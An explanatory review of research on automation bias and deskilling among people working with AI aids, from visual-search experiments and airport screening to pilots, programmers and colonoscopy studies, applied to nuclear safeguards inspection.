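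It is doubtful how much of this would apply to inspectors, because many of these workers were barely looking. With the 70%- and 80%-accurate aids, they accepted most of the false marks, which they could have rejected after a glance at one letter. The researchers tried to remove inattentive people by excluding anyone who scored below 60%. That works without an aid, since random clicking scores badly, but the aid may have hidden inattention as well as caused it. With the 90%-accurate aid, someone who answered "present" for every image with a box and "absent" for every other image, without examining a single letter, would have scored 93% and stayed in the sample.

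The same calculation shows why copying the AI is tempting. Workers without the qualification averaged 92% with that aid, so on average their own searching made them no more accurate than copying it would have. They received two dollars for the session and no feedback on their answers. A ceramics operator or a nuclear inspector has much stronger reasons to search, but a manager who judges them on overall accuracy or speed gives them the same incentive to copy.

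### Do better tools make people worse at catching errors?

Gastelum and colleagues report that as the aid became more accurate, people caught fewer of its errors, both false marks and unmarked targets. The 2024 analysis supports this only in part. Master workers rejected nearly all false marks when the aid was poor, and significantly fewer when it was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. For unmarked targets, Matzen and colleagues describe the decline as small or absent. The table shows a fall from 66% to 52%, but each person saw only four such images with the 90%-accurate aid.

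People got worse at finding unmarked targets most clearly in a version of the experiment where such targets made up two-thirds of the aid's errors. They found 46% of them when the aid was 70% accurate and 26% when it was 90% accurate. In the last two experiments, however, people were no worse at rejecting false marks when the aid was more accurate. There is good evidence that accurate aids make people miss unmarked targets, but mixed evidence that each improvement in accuracy makes them miss more.

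People who accepted a false mark answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not checked the letter. When a target was unmarked, people who missed it took about as long as people who found it. Matzen and colleagues infer that those who missed it had searched and failed. But in the unaided experiment, people spent longer on the targets they missed than on the ones they found, because they kept looking. Aided people did not spend that extra time, which suggests that they stopped sooner, although this compares different experiments.

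Participants again searched longer before missing an unmarked target when the researchers told them that correctly judging the images without a target was the most important part of the task. They also found more of these targets, 51% instead of 28% with the 70%-accurate aid. Warning people that the algorithm might miss a target did not help, and they still found only about 30%. With the effective instruction, people had a job to do on every unmarked image instead of just watching for a rare event.

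The mix of errors also mattered. With a 90%-accurate aid, people rejected 89% of false marks when these made up two-thirds of its errors, but only 50% when they made up one-third. Seeing false marks often may remind people that the tool makes mistakes. Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting safeguards tools to mark too much rather than too little, though this also has drawbacks.

Even a correct mark can lead an inspector to miss something else. Each letter image contained at most one target, but a suitcase may contain two weapons and a weld two cracks. Warden and colleagues describe earlier military research in which people wearing a headset that pointed to targets became worse at noticing other, more dangerous threats that it did not point to. An inspector who confirms a marked crack may likewise stop looking for unmarked ones. This does no harm if the marked crack is enough to reject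 the part, but it could if someone repairs that crack and puts the part into service.

### Does expertise protect people?

To get closer to safeguards work, the Sandia team replaced the letters with photographs of real structures. Participants had to say whether each photograph contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the tall, narrow-waisted kind found at many power stations. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam from an unseen source. The simulated aid was right 80% of the time. Most participants were again online workers, but a few were nuclear fuel cycle experts at Sandia.

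Both the online novices and the experts did better when the aid was right. When it was wrong, the novices did worse than they had without it, while the experts did about as well. The project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues), says that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest photographs.

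The expert result is encouraging but weak. Gastelum and colleagues call it a small case study and do not give the number of experts. Suppose ten experts each judged eight photographs in which the aid had left a tower unmarked, and eight similar photographs without the aid. If they found about 80% of the towers, chance alone could shift the difference between the two hit rates by 12 percentage points in either direction, so a real loss of ten points could easily go undetected.

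The experts' advantage may also not extend to searching. They knew what a cooling tower looks like, so they could reject a box around a smokestack that a novice might accept. But everyone in the letter task knew what a T looks like, and people still missed unmarked ones. Knowing the target helps an inspector judge a mark, but it doesn't make them search unmarked areas. The Sandia team expects safeguards inspectors to behave more like novices with unfamiliar equipment.

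Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions in a mammogram experiment. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate images on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

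Experience therefore helped, but even the best readers were wrong on about half of the images where the AI was wrong. This effect is larger than any the Sandia work found in professionals, and it comes from people doing a version of their real job. The two results measure different things, though, because the radiologists were judging between neighbouring categories on a scale, and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. Each reader's two scores also come from different mammograms, so part of the gap could reflect harder images.

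### What baggage screeners do with automated detection

Airport screeners are closer to nuclear inspectors than radiologists are, since they look for objects that someone may have hidden. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never screened a bag. Both groups searched 265 X-ray images for guns and knives, and half of the images contained one. Half of each group had an automated aid and could choose no help, a red frame around the whole bag, or a frame around the suspicious object.

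The students detected more with the aid than without it, while the screeners, who were better to begin with, did not measurably improve. Yet the screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, both when it signalled a target and when it signalled none.

The study can't establish whether this is over-reliance among professionals, because a screener who sees the knife gives the same answer as one who copies the aid. Better screeners will therefore agree with a mostly correct aid more often, and a fair measure of reliance has to separate seeing the weapon from copying the aid. The aid's only errors were false alarms and frames around the wrong object in bags that did contain a weapon. It never reported "no target" when there was one, so screeners who believed that message were always right. The experiment helps show how much professionals gain from an aid, but it could not test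 whether they overlook a weapon in a bag that the aid has cleared.

Professionals can also err by ignoring automation when it is right. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated bags with automated explosives detection. The automation helped little when screeners were already good at the task and more when they were not. In one condition, it raised an alarm on 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were correct. Screeners in that condition ignored about half of its correct alarms on difficult targets, a pattern psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

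False marks seemed to keep people alert in the letter experiments, but that lesson is harder to apply to explosives screening. A person can check a boxed letter in a moment and know whether the mark is right. Explosives have no fixed shape, so a screener may examine the marked area and still not know. For an inspector, the harm from a false mark depends on whether looking inside the box is enough to dismiss it. That might be enough for a mark on a drum seal, but often would not be for an anomaly score on a satellite image.

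A newer laboratory study also finds that people make too little use of good aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) gave 127 people a detection task with and without an aid, and varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability. People consistently performed worse than they would have if they had combined their own evidence with the aid's in the best possible way. The study attributes such shortfalls to a tendency to disregard aids. According to its subtitle, people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

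This may be consistent with the Sandia results, because the same inspector could both ignore correct alarms and miss unmarked targets. Someone who has already formed a view may give the AI's advice too little weight, as the radiologists in the knee study did when they rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. But when the AI marks nothing, the inspector may never examine the image closely enough to form a view.

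### What could reconcile the findings

The findings about experts probably differ partly because some targets are harder to judge than others. Anyone who knows what a cooling tower is can easily recognise one, so an expert has firm grounds for overruling the AI. The right BI-RADS category is often debatable, and a radiologist who is torn between two categories may reasonably let the AI decide. If this is right, experts are least likely to be misled by wrong advice on the cases they can most easily judge without help.

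The advice also differs in form and timing. A box shows the inspector where to look and leaves them to judge the object, but a suggested BI-RADS category is already a conclusion. The radiologists in the knee study committed to a reading before they saw the AI's answer, and they rarely gave up a correct one. It is reasonable to guess that this order helped, but no experiment described here changed only the timing.

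More convincing advice can do more harm when it is wrong. Warden and colleagues had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects, some of them wearing a headset that showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map, or a picture of the target. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of searches. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture when they were right, but people followed the most effective cue more blindly when it was wrong. People could compare an object with the picture, but they only had to follow the arrow. Inspectors may meet this problem if software begins to overlay marks on their view of a storage hall, rather than on photographs they examine later.

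Time pressure could also matter, because each unnecessary search uses time that inspectors are short of. The Sandia instructions were to answer as quickly as possible, and Chavaillaz and colleagues allowed 20 seconds per bag. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave participants either 5 or 10 seconds per bag, with an 85%-reliable aid on half of the trials. Participants had to uncover the image with a mouse, so the software could record how much of the bag each person had examined before deciding. An inspectorate could use this method to test more directly whether its staff examine less of an image when the AI has marked nothing.

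### Why some people rely on AI more than others

Average scores hide large differences between people. In one condition of the letter experiments, the aid was 90% accurate and all its errors were false marks. Most of the roughly 30 participants rejected most or all of those marks, but 11 accepted nearly every one. Only five did so when the aid was 70% accurate. If an inspectorate had a similar pattern, the problem would be with particular inspectors, and retraining everyone might do little to fix it.

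People who overestimated the aid's accuracy also caught fewer of its errors. Among participants whose aid was 50% accurate, those who overestimated its accuracy correctly judged 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it accurately. But Matzen and colleagues asked for the estimate at the end of the session, and someone who had overlooked many errors would naturally believe there had been few. The result therefore doesn't show that telling inspectors how accurate their tool is would be enough to help them catch its errors.

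Asking people how much they trust the AI may not identify those who rely on it too much. In the baggage experiment, screeners agreed with the aid more often than students did, but the two groups reported similar levels of trust. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large online experiment that looks for better predictors, including personality, workload and attitudes to AI. The experiment first measures each person's accuracy without help, then sets the simulated AI's accuracy to match. This is an improvement because it is often sensible to rely on an AI that is more accurate than you. If everyone used an equally accurate AI, weaker searchers would seem to over-rely on it more than they do. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

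These experiments provide no evidence of deskilling, because they measured what people did while the AI was on and did not retest them without it after long use. The baggage experiment took about an hour, far too short for a screener to lose a skill built up over months. Conversely, an inspector whose skill had already faded might never show over-reliance in a test, because they would not have found any of the targets alone.

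## How could working with AI weaken an expert's own skill?

Psychologists worried about automation eroding people's skills long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. An experienced operator changes the plant's output smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual.

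She made a similar argument about knowledge. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop the knowledge that helps in unusual situations only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Her paper draws on earlier studies but does not test these claims, and inspectors rarely have to steer anything in real time. Still, a welding inspector who has to explain a strange shadow on a radiograph needs this sort of knowledge, and AI could reduce both how often inspectors use it and how often they learn whether they were right.

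### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation for a decline in skill is less practice, and how much practice inspectors lose depends on what the AI does. A Euratom reviewer who examines only the events the software selects sees far less ordinary footage, and so has less chance to maintain a sense of what is normal. A ceramics operator who sees every part with its suspicious areas highlighted handles as many parts as before, but practises judging marks more than searching for them. An inspector who finishes an examination before seeing the AI's opinion loses no practice. If lack of practice is the cause, skill should fade over months, mostly in the steps the AI took over.

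Working with AI can deprive inspectors of feedback even if they keep practising. They already learn little about the defects they miss, and when the AI marks a crack before they have looked, they never find out whether they would have seen it alone. This should make them worse judges of their own reliability, and more practice without feedback shouldn't help much. But an inspector who commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's result gets more feedback than they would without AI, which is useful if the AI is usually right.

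Inspectors could also develop a habit of searching too briefly. An inspector who has learned that images the AI leaves unmarked are nearly always clean may keep searching unmarked images briefly when the AI is off, even though the lack of a mark is then no evidence that an image is clean. They would miss targets in areas they never looked at, but would still recognise a crack if a tester pointed to it.

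Finally, inspectors may try less hard when they work alone, or trust themselves less. Low effort should produce fast, careless answers. Low confidence should produce slow ones, more requests for a second opinion, and perhaps more flags on harmless items. Researchers who studied colonoscopy doctors suspect a loss of motivation and focus, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

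Lack of practice or feedback reduces an inspector's ability, while habit and low effort affect only how much of that ability the inspector uses. An inspector who has stopped searching carefully might resume doing so within a day of working without the AI, but one who has forgotten what an early crack looks like needs retraining. To tell these cases apart, a tester could give the inspector a short warm-up, plenty of time and a good reason to try. If the hit rate returns to its old level, the inspector still had the ability.

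A change in behaviour can still do lasting damage. An inspector who searches carelessly for a year loses a year of practice at searching. If the software fails tomorrow, inspectors who have only lost the habit of searching carefully will miss the same cracks as inspectors who have lost the ability.

### What pilots and accountants forgot

Airline pilots have flown with automation for decades, so they are a good group for testing Bainbridge's argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly a simulator with different automatic systems switched on or off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a navigation computer. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the computed steering commands turned off.

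The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact. When they flew an arrival manually without computed steering commands, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on 10% of assignments, compared with 2% on autopilot. For speed errors of more than 10 knots, the figures were 15% and 8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results may still be consistent with Bainbridge's expectation that physical skills deteriorate, because she was mainly concerned with fine control and timing, and a pilot could lose some of both and still stay within 300 feet.

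Pilots had much more trouble navigating without the computer, a skill none of them ever practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon, and 15 could fly to it. After that, many lost track of the procedure. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misplaced the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots remembered how to work the equipment but failed to keep checking where they were and what came next.

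The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced some. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, only nine worked out the problem. Pilots who sometimes practised such faults in refresher training did no better, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar ones.

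For an inspector, holding a probe steady is probably like steering a plane by hand, and working out what an odd reading means is like diagnosing a faulty instrument. Visual search is harder to compare with a pilot's work, because pilots scan a fixed set of dials, while an inspector has to decide where in an image to look and what counts as unusual. The fact that pilots kept their scanning skill is therefore only weak evidence that radiographers would keep their search skill.

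Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined. Some of the pilots may always have been poor at diagnosing faults. The study builds on a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and were tested before and after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. This supports the idea that disuse harms some skills more than others, but pilots who stop flying lose more practice than pilots who supervise a computer.

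In the simulator study, an experimenter also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigates. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Conscientiousness could also explain the link, since less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and make more mistakes. If the suggestion is right, experts can use automation for years and stay skilled as long as they keep working through the task in their heads.

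Lenharo describes a clearer case of forgetting, from a 2018 study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. A group of accountants had used an automated system, which did not involve AI, continuously for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Low effort probably doesn't explain this case, since trying harder does not bring back a forgotten procedure. The case is most relevant to inspectors who audit nuclear material ledgers, because they also follow set procedures. It is less relevant to inspectors who read images, because no one can learn to see a faint crack from a manual the way an accountant can relearn a procedure from written instructions. A single group also can't show how common this kind of forgetting is or how quickly it happens.

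### Giving up sooner after a few minutes of help

Experiments with chatbots show that unaided performance can suffer much faster than any established skill could fade. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone was given 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot preloaded with the answers for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The other group worked alone throughout. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated this with a test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension.

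The table shows how people did on the final three problems, which everyone had to do without AI. Cohen's d, which is similar to Hedges' g, measures the gap in solve rates.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI | Cohen's d (solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
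| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that check by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test everyone took alone. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

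Giving up accounts for at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest could come from careless answers, or from the practice the other group got by working through the earlier problems alone.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because people chose how to use the chatbot, although the groups had scored similarly beforehand. Those who sought answers also scored 11 points lower than on their first test, while the scores of the group without AI barely changed. Reduced effort seems the most likely reason, since adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes.

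Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. People who never struggle alone also may not learn what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation, or whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Inspectors are unlikely to give up at the same rate, because these participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas an inspector who skips a seal has visibly failed to do the job. But an inspector can spend less time on each image without anyone noticing, so the result is a good reason to record how long inspectors search when the AI is off.

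### Learning less while the AI helps

In a puzzle experiment, people with more reason to try did not become less accurate, although they may have learned less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to three groups and paid them for correct answers. The analysis covered 124 people. Each puzzle asked them to put six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two of the groups could request help, then alone again. Solving a puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed one object's correct position and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

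All three groups improved between the first and last phases. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The evidence that the cheap-help group improved less than the group without AI is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final phase, the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI. At most, cheap help slowed learning. Wu and colleagues also report that people who requested help did worse afterwards than those who did not, but participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

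The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying ability from their accuracy and speed. In the model, the expected gain in ability is

gain = α₀ + α₁ × starting ability + α₂ × solo share

where solo share is the proportion of time on a puzzle that someone spent working before asking for help. The estimate of α₂ was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who did more of the thinking themselves tended to gain more. The number of requests made no apparent difference. This is only an association, since people who like to work things out may also learn faster. It does suggest that an inspectorate should record how long inspectors examine an item before they consult the AI, as well as how often they consult it.

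*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the largest effect, from a trial with 52 professional and freelance programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (d = 0.74), according to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

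The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, skills that someone needs to supervise an AI that writes code. One likely reason is that programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those using AI, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Within the AI group, the seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the averages are weak evidence of how well either approach would work for others.

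More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether existing programming skill had declined, but their result matters for established inspectors, who have to learn something new whenever the inspectorate adopts a new seal or they visit an unfamiliar type of plant.

### Trainees become the next experts

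These experiments measured learning or effort within a single session, so they are more relevant to trainees than to veterans. They can't show whether someone who has read radiographs for 20 years would lose that skill after months of AI use. The pilot study is more relevant to veterans, but it offers trainees little reassurance because Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if pilots no longer master hand-flying in the first place.

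A trainee can also acquire a flawed skill that looks like a real one. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, calls this "mis-skilling" and distinguishes it from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire a skill at all. A trainee who learns what cracks look like mainly from the AI's marks could learn to miss the same cracks as the AI. That trainee might pass a test on ordinary cracks and still be useless at catching the AI's misses.

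Supervisors may not notice either problem, because AI can make a weak trainee's work look like a strong one's. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point about programmers. The study followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two major contests that ban AI and are held under in-person supervision. Its findings are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. The study is observational, so it cannot show that AI use caused the difference in skill.

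An inspectorate could likewise require trainees to pass a test without AI before they qualify, but it would need to supervise the test. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. Suppose an inspectorate has 60 inspectors who each find 80% of targets unaided, and every year it replaces three of them with newcomers who find 60%. After ten years, the average is 70%, although no veteran has got worse. The inspectorate would miss this decline if it retested only its veterans, and might wrongly conclude that they had lost skill if it looked only at the average.

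By then the organization would also have fewer people able to train newcomers or judge whether the AI's marks are right. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator training if that was impractical. Short sessions like these may be enough to maintain a skill, but trainees have to acquire it first.

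## Have experienced professionals lost skill after working with AI?

The best evidence on whether experts get worse at unaided inspection comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the bowel wall on live video. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, a type of polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) that can turn into cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp.

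This is much like an inspector's job, in that a trained person searches mostly normal material for a small target and the AI marks where to look. But the doctor also has to steer the camera behind folds, and the AI cannot mark a growth the camera never shows. Growths are also far more common than weapons in baggage or flaws in ceramics. Doctors in these studies found them in roughly a quarter to a third of patients.

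### Counting adenomas

The usual measure of a colonoscopy doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, confirmed by a pathologist. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination. Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

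The ADR is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. It is the product of two shares:

ADR = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor detects adenomas in 70% of those patients, which gives an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28%. If the ADR later falls to 22%, the doctor may now be detecting adenomas in only 55% of the patients who have them. Or the doctor's skill may be unchanged, and only 31% of the new patients have an adenoma. A study of lost skill therefore has to show that the earlier and later patients were similar.

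### Three studies with different answers

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported a decline among Polish doctors. Zhou (2025) describes that study's methods and results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline over three years at a Japanese centre. In the newest study, from Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) gave doctors an AI system, then took it away and found no significant change (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

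| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2021 to March 2022 | January 2021 to December 2023 | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | Staff of one centre, without novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all unaided | 4,712, half of them unaided | 5,013, about two-thirds of them unaided |
| Timing of the unaided colonoscopies | Before AI, and while doctors were also using AI | While doctors were also using AI | Before AI, and after its removal |
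| Measure | ADR | Trend in ADR | Share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (experienced doctors) |

### Poland: a drop within three months

Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, colonoscopies were randomly assigned, by examination date, to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared only the unaided colonoscopies, from the three months before the change and the three months after. The doctors, who had 28 years of experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

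A statistical model that allowed for differences between patients and between doctors gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. From a starting rate of 28.4%, that is a fall to about 21.5% (about 17% to 26%).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the main objections to this result, starting with the fact that the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection. They did, but the best-documented difference makes the decline harder to explain. Women made up 62% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones. Men are more likely to have adenomas (odds ratio 1.78 in the same data), so this change should have raised the detection rate by nearly one percentage point.

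Unrecorded differences are a more serious worry. Zhou notes that the article does not make clear whether every unaided patient in the later period was randomly assigned. If staff knew which days were AI days and chose those days for the patients most likely to have polyps, there would have been fewer adenomas to find on the unaided days.

The study also did not randomize which doctors were exposed to AI, or when. All of them got it at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, and that busier doctors may search less carefully. Allan Tucker, another computer scientist, mentions major changes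 to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study. The workload argument is plausible, but we can't tell from the total number of colonoscopies how many each doctor performed in a day.

Margondai and colleagues also doubt that skill really fell, since neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, declined significantly. The size of the first decline weakens this objection. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the ADR, and the drop just missed statistical significance (p = 0.071).

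Detection of advanced adenomas did hold steady, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But there were only about 90 of them in total, and the confidence interval includes changes of up to 0.03 in either direction, so the study can't rule out that detection fell by almost half. The steady rate is mildly reassuring about the most dangerous growths but is weak evidence about skill.

The missing withdrawal times matter more. Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the scope out, and a hurried inspection finds less. If doctors had sped up in their unaided colonoscopies, a fuller schedule might have rushed them, in which case AI wouldn't be the cause. Or they might have got used to moving on when the AI drew no box on the screen, and kept that pace when working without it. Withdrawal times for the unaided and AI-assisted colonoscopies, together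 with daily workloads, would have helped to separate these explanations.

Osmani asks whether someone with decades of experience could really lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had changed their habits. A change in habits seems much more likely. It also fits a laboratory experiment Zhou describes, in which people's eyes moved a shorter distance when they watched colonoscopy video with the AI on. That experiment measured people only during AI use, so it offers a possible mechanism but doesn't show that the habit persists when the AI is off. The doctors also averaged only about 34 later colonoscopies each, too few to tell whether all of them got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

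Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori accept much of this. In a published reply to letters about the study, they call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. They add that the decline might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and were not counted in the Polish detection rate. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who raised the point in one of the letters, cite evidence that AI does not improve detection of these growths. If so, the Polish study measured doctors' skill at finding growths that AI handles well, and nobody knows what happened to their skill at finding those for which they most need to rely on themselves.

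Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but dispute what it means. In another of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the study, they argue that doctors may be reallocating skill. A doctor who can rely on the AI to watch each frame might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The writers consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong, and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots.

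This is a reasonable way to think about a tool that is always on, but the Polish patients examined without AI needed the frame-by-frame vigilance and may not have got it. The idea can be tested, because doctors who had shifted their effort should expose more of the bowel than before, but the Polish figures don't include a measure of this.

### Japan: three years without a decline

Okumura and colleagues had AI in half of their centre's endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it. They classed doctors as high detectors if their ADR before AI was at least 25%, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked each group's results with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when doctors beat a target rate and falls when they do worse. With a target of 25%, for example, each colonoscopy that found an adenoma would add 0.75 to the total and each one that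 didn't would subtract 0.25. A doctor who found adenomas in 30 of 100 patients would finish with a total of 5.

In the rooms without AI, the high detectors kept up their higher rate and seemed to improve faster. The low detectors showed no significant change. Anyone chosen for a high past score tends to score a little lower next time, because luck contributed to the first score, so the high detectors' result is more impressive than it may look. The low detectors should have improved a little for the same reason, so their lack of significant change could hide a small loss of skill.

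Three years is long enough for a lasting loss to appear, which is the study's great advantage over the Polish one. But as Pedersen and colleagues rightly point out, doctors can also improve for other reasons in that time. If experience added three points to a doctor's detection rate and AI took away three, the cumulative sum would show no decline. This method is also better for detecting when a trend changes than for determining how large a loss the data can rule out.

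The study covered a single centre and a selected group of patients, about a quarter of the 18,962 people who had a colonoscopy there. The researchers excluded 13,245 people and lost about 1,000 more when they matched similar patients across the two groups.

The groups may have differed despite the matching, as a debate in the journal suggests. Henry and East noticed that doctors found more large adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives figures of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% and 0.7% for cancers.

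The raw counts in that reply are less alarming than the percentages. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each, which is practically no difference. The percentages appear to be shares of all growths found. Doctors find more small growths with AI, so the serious ones make up a smaller share even when their number stays the same. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. Doctors found 31 without AI and 16 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

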